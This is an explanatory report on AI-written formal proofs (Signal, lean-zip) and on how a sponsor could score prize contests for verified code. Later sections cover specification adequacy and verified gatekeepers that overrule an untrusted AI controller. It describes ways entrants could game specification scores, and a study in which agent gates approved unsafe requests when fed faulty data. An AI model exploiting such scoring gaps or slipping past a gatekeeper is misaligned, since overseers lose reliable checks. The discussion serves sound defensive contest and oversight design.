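The proofs cover the handshake and the ratchet, including forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Some are symbolic and others are computational. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. A computational proof allows for attackers who try to break the encryption itself, and relies on assumptions about how hard that is. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover only attackers without a quantum computer, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum attacker.

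As a check, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each violated a security theorem. They found no new flaws in the current code.

The verified program is a small command-line tool linked to libsignal, and it handles only one-to-one conversations. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through something like timing or power use) as outside the proof. These are serious omissions for an ordinary user. A commenter on Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) argues that strong encryption helps little when an attacker can read messages on the phone itself.

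Even so, about seven months after Signal Shot launched, DeepMind seems to have done much of what the project planned for the stage that connects protocols to code. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

### lean-zip and the faults outside its proof

lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, is small enough to show exactly what a proof about a real program covers. De Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*, gives its main theorem. Write C(d, ℓ) for the result of compressing data d at compression level ℓ, and D for decompression. Then

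D(C(d, ℓ)) = d for every level ℓ and all data d smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte).

In words, decompression always recovers the original data if that data is below a size limit. A newer version in Lean's June slides lets the user choose the limit.

That is a strong guarantee for a backup tool, but the theorem leaves out a lot:

- whether compression makes the data any smaller (two functions that just copied their input would also satisfy the theorem)
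- whether lean-zip can exchange files with other zlib programs
- what happens when the compressed data is damaged or malicious
- how much time and memory the program needs
- the separate code that opens ZIP and tar archives
- Lean's compiler and runtime, meaning the support code that every compiled Lean program uses

Other evidence fills some of these gaps. For example, lean-zip has further proofs about parts of its compression method, and it passed zlib's test suite.

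In April 2026 a blogger tested the program by having a Claude agent attack it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how the blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran about 106 million tests on automatically generated inputs over roughly 19 hours and found two faults.

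One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, but it calculates the sum in 64 bits. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. It was in the trusted computing base, which the proof did not cover.

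The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive reader, which accepted the size listed for a ZIP file's contents without checking it. A tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The proof didn't cover this fault either, because nobody had proved anything about the archive reader. The agent found no memory faults in the Lean code itself.

The original C library did worse in a recent audit, whose findings included a high-severity buffer overflow, an infinite loop and a memory leak (James, 2026, *zlib security audit by 7asecurity*). The comparison is loose because the auditors and the agent used different methods on different features, but the results suggest that the proof removed the kind of bug it was supposed to remove.

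The blog post also shows how easily people overestimate what a proof covers. It first describes the stripped-down code as only the verified code, and only later explains that the archive reader had no theorems. If an expert in verification can fail to separate verified from unverified code, most users of a "verified" program will too. A sponsor should therefore require winners to publish a plain list of what they did not prove.

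### What the work costs

The usual reference point for how much work verification takes is seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters) that verifying 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. That is around 340 lines per person-year, or roughly five hours of work per line.

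No 2026 project seems to have published a directly comparable figure. The best measurement is for the borrow checker of Move, a blockchain programming language. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects unsafe uses of memory. According to Lean's June slides, Ilya Sergey formalised and verified Move's in 27 working days with Claude's help, and estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI. By that estimate, AI made the work about four or five times faster, though Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas. The time spent per line of verified code can't be calculated from the result's 39,000 lines, because they are Lean definitions and proofs.

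The DeepMind project took four weeks. If all nine authors had worked on it full time, that would be about 0.7 person-years, or under 3% of the effort for seL4. This is only a rough guess, and it leaves out the computing bill, which may be large, and the work of building AlphaProof Code. The two projects also proved different things about different kinds of code.

Proof length is an even worse measure of cost or progress. The summary of DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million lines, about half the paper's figure. AI agents can produce long proofs cheaply, so a sponsor who paid by the line would encourage longer proofs, even though shorter ones are usually easier to maintain.

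### How to turn the collaboration into a contest

Signal Shot already has most of what a contest needs, apart from the money. A sponsor could turn its stages into a ladder of paid milestones:

| Milestone | What earns the payment | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A formal requirement for a listed function or protocol | Maintainers and paid reviewers |
| Function | A proof that the code meets the requirement | Proof checker |
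| Connection | A proof that the code as a whole has a stated security property | Proof checker |
| Adoption | The proof runs as part of the maintainers' release process | Maintainers |
| Upkeep | The proof still holds for the current release a year later | Proof checker |

The sponsor should publish the list of properties and the payment for each beforehand, so that entrants can't split one property into ten and collect ten payments. Most of the money should probably go to the connection milestone, because the agents tested on Vero had much more trouble proving properties of a whole system than properties of a single call.

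Specifications deserve a separate payment because mistakes in them can go unnoticed for a long time. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library, found that the library's formal specification of ML-KEM did not match the published standard. One rounding step used the fixed number 1664 where the standard requires a power of two that depends on the compression setting. The error dated from the file's first version in August 2024. Any code proved to match that specification would have computed the wrong function.

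Adoption is the best evidence that a proof is useful to someone. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA also asks applicants for a plan to get their verified systems into use. Users would have to switch libraries to adopt lean-zip, whereas Signal could adopt the DeepMind proof without changing its code and would only have to keep checking the proof. Signal's chief technology officer has said that the work increased his confidence in the code, which is encouraging but is not a commitment to rerun the proofs.

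An earlier project made proofs part of the normal work of Signal's engineers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how proofs about the core of Signal's newest ratchet run automatically with the project's other checks. If a programmer's change could make the program crash, the check fails. Signal's engineers can maintain and extend the proofs themselves. The proofs cover only a small part of the code and establish much weaker properties than the DeepMind proofs do.

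If the prize were paid only for work that the maintainers adopt, they would have a veto over it. They may be slow or short of staff, or have good reasons to reject a change that makes verification easier but slows the program. It would be fairer to pay perhaps half the prize for the proof and the rest for adoption and upkeep. The sponsor should also pay the maintainers for their time and bar them from judging their own entries.

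Proofs need upkeep because widely used code changes constantly. A proof about machine code is especially likely to break, since a new compiler version can change the instructions even when the source stays the same. Proofs about source code may last longer. According to Lean's June slides, SymCrypt's proofs adapt as engineers rewrite the code for particular processors, and Son Ho of Microsoft says the team verifies code faster than it can write it. If agents can repair most broken proofs, upkeep will take little effort, and a payment after one year would be a simple way to find out.

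Proof checkers can have faults, which is another reason to check again. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026.

### Realism against fair comparison

This format is much closer to real conditions than a set of small tasks. The code has users, old design decisions and a history of bugs, and a finished proof protects people straight away. A sponsor also gets something of lasting value even if no team reaches the highest level.

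This format is a poor way to compare teams or AI systems. Teams prove different properties of varying difficulty, and later entrants can build on lemmas that others have published. If only the first proof of each property earns money, entrants have a reason to withhold useful lemmas, which would damage the collaboration. The sponsor could use the maps of which proofs depend on which lemmas to give early contributors a share of later prizes. To compare teams, it could also hold short contests in which each team gets the same unverified function and the same computing budget.

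Money and computing power will probably matter a great deal too. If a sponsor had posted a large prize for the connection milestone in April, DeepMind could probably have claimed much of it in November after four weeks of work. That would have been good for Signal's users but would have done little for smaller teams, and the sponsor would have paid for work DeepMind did anyway.

The choice of target is therefore the sponsor's biggest risk. Signal was a good choice in April because its maintainers were willing to take part, its protocol had public specifications, and a translator existed for its programming language. A sponsor starting now would have to choose among the remaining parts, such as group chats, key generation and the phone apps, or pick another program. Cryptographic code is also easier to verify than most software because published standards define most of what it should compute.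 Few other programs have such precise specifications, so success on Signal is only weak evidence that the approach would work on a hospital's record system or the software that runs an AI agent. A sponsor could spread the risk by opening ladders for three or four quite different programs and moving the money from any target that someone else finishes first.

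## Scoring whether a specification is adequate

Most software has no published standard like those behind Signal's cryptography, so reviewers have no agreed document to check a formal specification against. A proof checker can compare code with the specification, but no tool can mechanically compare the specification with what people want, because their wishes exist only in their heads and in ordinary language. Adequacy is therefore the hardest thing to score in any of the five formats.

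*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) cites a study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems. Some of the faults came from wrong or incomplete specifications, so a valid proof could not have prevented them.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the translation of informal wishes into checkable specifications a grand challenge in itself. One example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, depending on whether the user wants to keep one copy of the 2. An AI system could write a program for either reading and prove it correct. Lahiri's central point is that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. Every scoring method therefore needs a substitute for the user, such as a set of examples or a panel of experts,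 and an entrant can exploit whatever the substitute misses.

### Soundness and completeness against tests

The cheapest substitute is a set of examples. Let T be a set of tests, each a pair (i, o) of an input and a correct output. Write φ(i, o) if the specification φ accepts output o for input i. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, calls φ sound with respect to T if

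φ(i, o) holds for every pair (i, o) in T.

To measure completeness, the organiser pairs each input with some wrong outputs. If W is the set of these wrong pairs, then

completeness of φ = (number of pairs in W that φ rejects) ÷ (number of pairs in W).

Lahiri generated up to five wrong outputs per test by making small random changes to the correct output, such as dropping an element from a list or adding a few units to a number. An organiser can use this method to score a specification before anyone has written the code.

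GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. For the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. The specification had two requirements: every element of the result appears in both inputs, and no element appears twice in the result. The corrected version keeps the second requirement and strengthens the first, so that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both inputs.

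| Output | Weak specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects (4 is not in the first list) | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects (2 appears twice) | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 3] | Rejects (1 is not in the second list) | Rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this test. The weak one rejects three of the five wrong outputs, so its completeness is 0.6. The corrected one rejects all five and scores 1. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the weak specification for every possible input.

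The score depends heavily on which wrong outputs the organiser chooses. The weak specification would score 0 if the organiser chose only [], [2] and [3], but 1 with [1], [4] and [5]. Lahiri argues in a 2026 article that the wrong outputs should reflect mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model to propose wrong outputs, focusing on boundary cases and off-by-one errors, and uses the share that a specification rejects as a training reward.

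Examples can also leave it unclear what a specification should require. The corrected specification accepts [3, 2] as well as [2, 3]. That is a fault if the user wants the original order, but if order doesn't matter, a specification that required it would be unsound. Somebody has to decide whether order matters before the contest, or entrants will lose points for a reasonable guess.

An entrant who knows the tests can cheat easily. A specification that requires the result [2, 3] for the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and allows any result for other inputs, would get full marks on this test. The organiser therefore has to keep the tests hidden and use enough of them. If a specification accepts 1% of the mistakes that the organiser samples from, the chance that it rejects 300 random ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A specification that rejects all 300 therefore probably accepts less than 1% of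 such mistakes. The same confidence for 0.1% would require about 3,000.

Some specifications are also hard to test because a computer can't run them directly. Lahiri's 2024 tool uses the Dafny verifier to try to prove that a specification holds for one specific input and output. The proof can fail even when the specification is good. For example, to show that 97 is prime, the verifier has to check every smaller number that might divide it. The tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications in its dataset, partly for this reason and partly because it parsed some of the files incorrectly.

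### Deliberately altered programs

If a working program exists, an organiser can alter the program instead of its output. Each altered copy, called a mutant, contains one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. If the verifier accepts a mutant, the specification may be too weak to exclude that fault. The score is the share of mutants that the verifier rejects.

The security firm Certora has run paid contests on this basis since at least 2023. Entrants write specifications, called rules, for programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Zoid's *Practical Guide to Certora Formal Verification Contests* describes a mutant that sends a transferred token to the program itself instead of the recipient. A rule that the recipient must own the token after the transfer catches this fault, because it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

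One of the best-documented contests covered part of Blend v2, a lending system, in February and March 2025. It ran beside an ordinary bug-hunting contest on the same system. Code4rena's *Blend V2 Audit + Certora Formal Verification details* (2025) lists a total of $125,000 in prizes, of which up to $20,000 was for specifications. The contest rules from Certora (2025) divide that sum as follows:

| Pool | Amount | What earns a share |
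|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $14,000 | Catching mutants that stay secret until the contest ends |
| Real bugs | $4,000 | A rule that fails because of an actual bug in the program |
| Participation | $2,000 | Catching mutants that Certora publishes at the start |

If n entrants catch the same mutant, they share 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ points equally. A sole catcher gets 1 point, while each of ten catchers gets about 0.04. A sponsor should want this because it rewards entrants for thinking of properties that nobody else has considered.

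Entrants can also score more under this formula by using fake accounts. If four others have caught a mutant, a fifth entrant would get 0.9⁴ ÷ 5, or about 0.13 points, with one account and 2 × 0.9⁵ ÷ 6, or about 0.20, with two. Certora forbids team members from submitting the same work more than once, and a sponsor who copied the formula would also need to check identities.

In a September review, Certora (2025) reported that 21 participants wrote 996 rules for Blend, of which 229 caught at least one mutant. In a second contest, on the trading system Aquarius, 26 participants wrote 1,627 rules, of which 456 caught at least one. Together the contests offered $40,000, or about $58 for each rule that caught a mutant. That seems cheap, although it leaves out the cost of making the mutants and judging the entries. One Blend rule, which caught three mutants, requires that a deposit followed by an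 equal withdrawal leave the pool's totals unchanged.

A rule that catches no mutants may still be useful, because it may describe a property that none of them broke. Certora acknowledges in its contest rules that broad properties can matter more than the number of mutants caught, and promises to adjust future mutants accordingly.

A more serious problem is that this method assumes the original program is correct. Certora accepts a coverage rule only if it passes on the original code. If the program behaves in a way its users don't want, an entrant who specifies the behaviour users do want gets nothing for it from the largest pool. A rule that copied the program's own logic could catch nearly every mutant but could never expose a bug in the original. Certora tells entrants not to submit such copies, and it can withdraw a mutant that only low-quality rules caught. Somebody has to judge which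 rules are low-quality, so the scoring isn't fully automatic.

The pool for real bugs partly makes up for this. A rule that exposes a high-severity bug earns 10 points, against 3 for medium and 1 for low, and only the person who reported the bug may submit a rule for it. This pool used to be a larger share of the prize money. Code4rena's *Certora-GMX Formal Verification* (2023) lists $22,000 of that contest's $40,000 for high- and medium-severity bugs, or 55%, compared with 20% for Blend. A smaller share probably makes income more predictable for entrants, but it also means most of the money rewards descriptions of what the code already does.

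Some mutants also behave exactly like the original, so no sound specification can catch them. Amaral and colleagues made 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, and the programs' specifications caught 82% on average. One person then spent eight hours examining 284 of the uncaught mutants by hand. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, and the other 50 could not be classified. One weak specification, for a function that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a function that did nothing would have passed.

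An empty specification, one that accepts every output, can still score above zero. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing scoring method on a short Java program that swaps upper and lower case. Of 33 mutants, an exact specification caught 94%, a weak one 36% and an empty one 9%. The empty specification scored above zero because the verifier failed to prove a safety check in the altered code, and the method counts any failed proof as a catch. The exact specification missed two mutants because they were equivalent to the original program.

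In this example, the weak specification's precondition, which states the inputs it covers, left out valid characters such as "+". The postcondition, which states what the output must be, allowed too many results. Repairing the precondition raised the score only from 0.36 to 0.39. Misu and colleagues therefore score the soundness and completeness of each part separately, which gives four scores. A contest in which entrants write their own specifications needs this separation, because an entrant could otherwise restrict the precondition to a few easy inputs and write a perfect postcondition for those.

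### Equivalence to a hidden specification

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the Lean benchmark with 161 tasks, uses a stricter test. Each task has a hidden reference specification. An AI system reads an English description of the task and writes its own specification, then has to prove that the two specifications are equivalent. Finally, it has to write a program that provably meets the reference specification.

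This method is much harder to game than tests, because an equivalence proof covers every input and an empty specification fails. Thakur and colleagues also wrote the references in a form that Lean cannot execute, so an entrant can't copy the program out of the specification. For example, the Fibonacci reference defines when a number counts as the nth Fibonacci number but doesn't include a function that computes it.

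However, the method relies completely on the reference. *VERINA* (2025) notes that CLEVER's scoring assumes a sound and complete one. Thakur and colleagues spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it, or about 107 hours in total, and Sosso and colleagues still found arguable errors in half of them. In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the error was a mistake in writing the Lean. For example, 15 references used "P and Q" where they needed "if P, then Q". If P is a condition on the input, no program can guarantee "P and Q", because a program can't control its input. Many of the other errors came from misreading the English description.

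A description can also have more than one reasonable meaning. Sosso and colleagues found 13 further tasks where the reference was sound but the agents' specifications followed a different, defensible reading. Over two runs, their best agent wrote specifications that it judged valid for 158 of the 161 tasks, but it could prove equivalence to the reference for only 62. They then asked it to list every admissible reading of the 105 tasks it had failed to match in the second run. It wrote 290 specifications, but only 15 matched a reference, and the total rose to 67 tasks. Even a very careful entrant would often fail a test that requires equivalence to a reference.

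CLEVER's equivalence theorem also had a loophole. It says that for every program f,

(f meets P on all inputs) if and only if (f meets Q on all inputs).

If no program can satisfy P or Q, both sides of the theorem are false for every f, so the theorem is true. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. An organiser could prevent this by requiring, for each specification, a working program that provably meets it.

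In 2025 the best systems took only one of the 161 tasks from description to verified program. Sosso and colleagues' best agent completed 59, and faulty references probably explain many of the remaining failures.

Lahiri's 2024 paper adds that equivalence gives no partial credit, so a nearly perfect specification scores zero, just like an empty one. A sponsor also has to write the correct specification before the contest can start. Equivalence is therefore a reasonable way to test how well AI systems write specifications, but a poor way to obtain one that nobody has written yet.

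### A second team

A sponsor with no reference could give the same description to two teams. The first writes a specification, and the second writes a program without seeing it. A verifier then checks whether the program meets the specification. If it doesn't, at least one team made a mistake or the description is ambiguous.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tried this with language models on 96 clinical trial descriptions, which contain numerical conditions for taking part. With the same model in both roles, the program met the specification in 59.3% of the cases that could be compared. Three pairings of different models agreed between 14.3% and 53.0% of the time. These figures probably understate how often two careful teams would agree, because the models were fairly small and Maji told one to follow the literal wording and the other to infer limits that the text only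 implied. A contest should give both teams the same instructions.

Agreement is only informative if the teams work independently. When Maji gave both models the same list of facts extracted from the text, 50 of 52 programs passed immediately, because the list left almost no room for the models' outputs to differ. In another case, the program got its answer by calling the first model's specification. An organiser can ban such calls automatically, but it is harder to stop two teams from sharing notes. Two teams that use the same AI model may also misread a description in the same way, and the verifier would count that as agreement.

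A useful variation would give the second team only the formal specification and pay the team to write the least useful program that satisfies it. For the weak common-elements specification, that program would always return an empty list, and people who can't read Dafny or Lean would see immediately that something was wrong. Sosso and colleagues have some evidence for this idea. Having their agents write programs for the specifications they had written exposed empty, contradictory and overly loose ones that the equivalence check had missed.

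### Review by people who know the field

Experts can also read the specifications directly. At VerifyThis 2026, 24 teams received problems in ordinary language and pseudocode and wrote their own specifications, programs and proofs. According to LMF (2026), a French research laboratory whose members won the main prize, the evaluation considered correctness and completeness. Expert review is practical for a few problems and a few dozen teams, but reading thousands of specifications would be slow and expensive. An entrant could also submit a long specification that omits one important requirement, hoping that tired reviewers won't notice.

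The people who know most about a hospital or a power grid usually can't read formal specifications, but they can judge examples. Lahiri's 2026 article describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. If the program should find the elements two lists have in common, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, the result should not contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised correct judgements of AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the effect is large.

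A contest could find its questions in the same way. If ten entrants write specifications for one task, the organiser can search for cases that some of the specifications accept and others reject, and show only those to the experts. The experts' answers would then become new tests for every entrant. This would use the experts' time well, but it would miss any mistake that all ten entrants made.

Attackers may find such mistakes later. Code4rena's *Blend V2 Audit + Certora Formal Verification* (2025) lists 21 vulnerabilities of high or medium severity from the bug hunt that ran alongside the Blend specification contest. One of the most serious let users take other users' reward tokens. It was in the component the specification contest covered, but in a file outside the contest's scope, so no score based on mutants of the in-scope files could have revealed it. A sponsor could hold back part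 of the prize until attackers have had a few months to look.

### How well automated scores match human judgement

The most direct comparison is in Lahiri's 2024 paper, which used a dataset where researchers had labelled each specification as wrong, weak or strong. For the 64 specifications the tool could handle, the scores mostly agreed with the labels. With a few exceptions, strong specifications had completeness scores above 0.66 and weak ones had scores below it.

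Several of the exceptions were human errors. The researchers had labelled three weak specifications as strong. The first was the common-elements specification. The second, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could meet it by returning a huge number. The third was for removing one list's elements from another, and an empty list satisfied that one too. The tool also reported three strong specifications as unsound because somebody had copied the tests incorrectly, with one test giving the cube of 5 as 25.

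Amaral and colleagues later used mutants to find another weak specification from the same project that the earlier automated checks had missed. Misu, who led work on the original dataset, acknowledged the errors and has since worked with Lahiri on Spec-Harness.

These results are encouraging, but the sample of 64 specifications is small and excludes those that were too hard for the tool. Lahiri also chose the 0.66 threshold after seeing the scores, so it may not work as well on other tasks.

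In the CLEVER audit, the main AI agent's review, which the researchers also inspected, marked 81 tasks as having a faulty reference or a faulty definition that the reference relied on. Two agents based on other models together flagged 77 of the 81. Agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. CLEVER's own team accepted these findings, but it had already read the arguments for them, so its acceptance is weaker evidence than a blind review would have been.

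Other automated methods found far fewer of these faults. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study, which tested the specifications on generated inputs, flagged only 18 tasks. Trying to write verified programs exposed only about half of the faulty references, because agents could often satisfy a wrong specification. AI agents that read the specification beside the English description currently seem to be the best first filter. Human experts could then focus on the disputed cases and on checking the tests.

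### Averages and thresholds

An organiser still has to turn several measurements into a payment. Let s be the share of correct outputs that a specification accepts, and c the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The obvious rule is to pay in proportion to the average of s and c, and it works badly:

| Specification | s | c | Average | Product | Passes if both are at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
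| Empty (accepts everything) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Impossible (rejects everything) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Weak common elements | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| Corrected common elements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

If each task's score is the average of s and c, an entrant who submitted an empty specification for each of 100 tasks would get 50 points, as many as someone who wrote 50 perfect specifications and skipped the other tasks. A minimum threshold on each measure would give the empty specifications no points, because a perfect s couldn't make up for a c of 0.

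Multiplying the two numbers also gives an empty specification nothing, but it awards 60% of the prize to the weak specification that an empty list satisfies. Some partial credit may be justified, since weak specifications can still be useful. Lahiri's 2026 article reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. A sponsor could reward weak but useful specifications from a small separate pool, as Certora does for participation, and keep the main prize for specifications that pass every threshold.

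A threshold of 0.66 would be too low for a safety guarantee, because a specification could accept a third of the wrong outputs and still pass. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) counts a sound specification as complete only if the verifier rejects every mutant. Under this rule, however, even the exact specification for the case-swapping program would fail if the set contained equivalent mutants. A fair compromise would be to require a perfect score but let entrants appeal by submitting a machine-checked proof that a mutant behaves like the original. The organiser would then remove that mutant for everyone.

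The organiser also has to count missing and failed entries as zero. The older method that Misu and colleagues examined calculates completeness only for specifications that pass the verifier. Under this method, one model scored 100% for completeness even though it had produced acceptable specifications for only 0.1% of the tasks.

Thresholds would have a large effect. Misu and colleagues collected thousands of Java specifications that the verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. A contest that paid for every verified specification would have paid for nearly three times as many as one that applied these modest thresholds.

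Entrants should get some feedback before the deadline. Misu and colleagues found that AI agents wrote better specifications when they could see their four scores, and the improvement carried over to tests they had not seen. The organiser could publish one set of tests for practice and hold back another for the final score, much as Certora does with its mutants.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short functions with a clear right answer. Lahiri's 2026 article lists side effects, concurrency and changing requirements among the unsolved problems. For a system that runs continuously, each test would have to be a whole sequence of events, and someone would have to decide whether the outcome was acceptable. Engineers could probably agree on this for a power grid's voltage limits, but they would find it much harder for an AI assistant with broad permissions. A good score would also not show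 whether the world model contains errors.

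## Verified gatekeepers in simulated physical systems

In most software contests, the world model is little more than the rules of a programming language. For a controller in a power grid or a chemical plant, the world model must also cover pumps, wires, weather and customers, and an error in any of these parts can make a valid proof useless. A simulated physical system is the cheapest place to test the world model.

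The organiser supplies a simulator and an untrusted AI controller, which proposes actions such as opening a valve. Each entrant supplies a world model, a safety specification and a gatekeeper with a certificate, meaning evidence that a simple program can check. The gatekeeper passes on the actions it can prove safe and replaces the others. The score combines safety with useful work, because an entrant could otherwise win with a gatekeeper that replaced every action.

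Gaps in an entrant's specification are easier to catch here than in a contest about software. The organiser can keep its own list of harmful outcomes, such as an overflow or a blackout, and count them in the simulator even if the specification doesn't mention them.

Engineers already use similar designs for ordinary controllers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for screening AI agents' changes to cloud systems, describes two of them. In a Simplex architecture, a verified baseline controller overrides a more advanced one when the system nears its safety limits. A shield monitors a learning system's actions and corrects any that would break a rule.

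A team can also verify the controller's neural network in advance, for every situation in the model. ARIA's original thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme allows for both approaches, and notes that checking actions one at a time helps when verifying every case in advance would take exponential computation. Checking each action also suits a contest, because the organiser can swap in a different controller without invalidating anyone's certificate. But each check has to be fast, because a grid operator with an overloaded line can't wait an hour for a proof.

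### A gatekeeper for a water tank

Take a tank whose level x has to stay between 0 and 10. In each step, the controller chooses an inflow u from 0 to 3, and customers draw an amount d from 0 to 2 that nobody knows in advance. The next level is

x′ = x + u − d.

The gatekeeper has to allow for both extremes of demand. If nobody draws water, the level rises to x + u, which has to be at most 10. If customers draw 2, the level becomes x + u − 2, which has to be at least 0. The gatekeeper therefore permits an inflow u only if

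2 − x ≤ u ≤ 10 − x.

Suppose the controller proposes an inflow of 3 at level 9. With no demand, the level would reach 12, so the gatekeeper cuts the inflow to 1, the most it can permit. If the controller proposes no inflow at level 0.5, the gatekeeper raises it to 1.5.

The entrant can prove that this works with a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the system's state with three properties:

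- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- No permitted step takes the system from a state where B is zero or negative to one where B is positive.

If such a function exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state, however many steps it takes. For the tank, B(x) = x(x − 10) works, because it is zero or negative from 0 to 10 and positive everywhere else. The last property follows from the gatekeeper's rule, which gives

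0 ≤ x + u − 2 ≤ x + u − d ≤ x + u ≤ 10.

The entrant also has to prove that the gatekeeper always has a permitted inflow to choose. They can do this with a simple rule that lets in 2 when the current level, x, is 8 or less and nothing when it is higher. The level ends between x and x + 2 in the first case and between x − 2 and x in the second, so it stays between 0 and 10. The same rule can serve as the fallback controller, which takes over if the AI controller crashes or the gatekeeper can't finish a proof in time.

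Real equipment reacts more slowly, which makes the certificate harder to find. Suppose the valve can change the inflow by at most 1 per step. At level 7, an inflow of 3 can't raise the level above 10 in one step, but the inflow can then fall only to 2, so the tank overflows if nobody draws water for two steps. The certificate therefore has to depend on the current inflow as well as the level. After a step with an inflow of 3, the level has to be at most 7, because even the fastest shutdown adds another 2 + 1 = 3.

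Demand may also be random, with rare peaks that no pump could meet. No certificate can then rule out failure, but a similar function can put an upper bound on its probability. Suppose V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next. Then a system that starts at x₀ reaches an unsafe state with probability at most V(x₀). Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale, and ARIA's original thesis lists a version of it among the useful kinds of certificate.

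For a system with thousands of variables, nobody could write such functions by hand. ARIA's May 2026 thesis therefore suggests neural certificates as one possible solution. An AI system learns the function, and a small trusted checker confirms that it has the required properties. The contest organiser would only have to run the checker.

### When the model is wrong

Now suppose that demand can reach 2.5. At level 1, the gatekeeper may permit an inflow of 1, so the tank can supply only 2. If customers try to draw 2.5, the tank runs dry. The proof is still valid for the model, which assumes that demand stays between 0 and 2.

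The repair is easy once somebody knows the true range. The gatekeeper's rule still works with 2.5 in place of 2, because the pump can supply 3. But if demand stayed at 3.5, the tank would eventually run dry under any gatekeeper, and the utility would need a bigger pump.

The gatekeeper also depends on its measurements. If the level sensor can be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, a reading of 9 could mean 9.5, so the gatekeeper should permit an inflow of at most 0.5. An AI controller that uses the same sensor gets the same wrong reading, so its agreement with the gatekeeper is not independent evidence of safety.

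*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested gates for AI agents on a simulated electricity grid and found that a gate with the same faulty data as the agent often approved the agent's unsafe requests. Xia also cites a different gate whose unsafe approvals rose to 30% when its records overstated the capacity of power lines by 20%. None of the actions it approved broke its own rule, so the fault was in the records.

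### Combining safety with useful work

A gatekeeper can permit more if its world model is narrower. An entrant who assumed that demand never fell below 1 could permit an inflow of 2 instead of 1 at level 9. Rewarding useful work therefore gives entrants a reason to make optimistic assumptions about the world, so the organiser needs a strong penalty for assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

The simplest solution is to rank only safe entries. An entry would score zero if its certificate were invalid or if a harmful outcome occurred in conditions its own model covers. The organiser would rank the others by useful work. If the score were a weighted sum of safety and useful work, an entrant could offset a flood with lower electricity bills.

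Useful work needs a reference point. ARIA's original thesis set the goal of beating controllers without certificates on both performance and resilience, and asked for applications where an existing method was available for comparison. For the tank, the measure could be the daily cost of pumping, since electricity is cheaper at some hours than others. Suppose the fallback controller costs £100 a day and the best controller without a gatekeeper costs £60. An entrant who gets the cost down to £70 would score

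(100 − 70) ÷ (100 − 60) = 75%.

A gatekeeper that always used the fallback would score zero.

The organiser should test each gatekeeper with several controllers. A hostile controller that keeps trying to flood the tank is a good test of safety, but it forces so many interventions that the test shows little about how much useful work the gatekeeper allows. A competent controller is better for measuring that, because a good gatekeeper should rarely have to overrule it.

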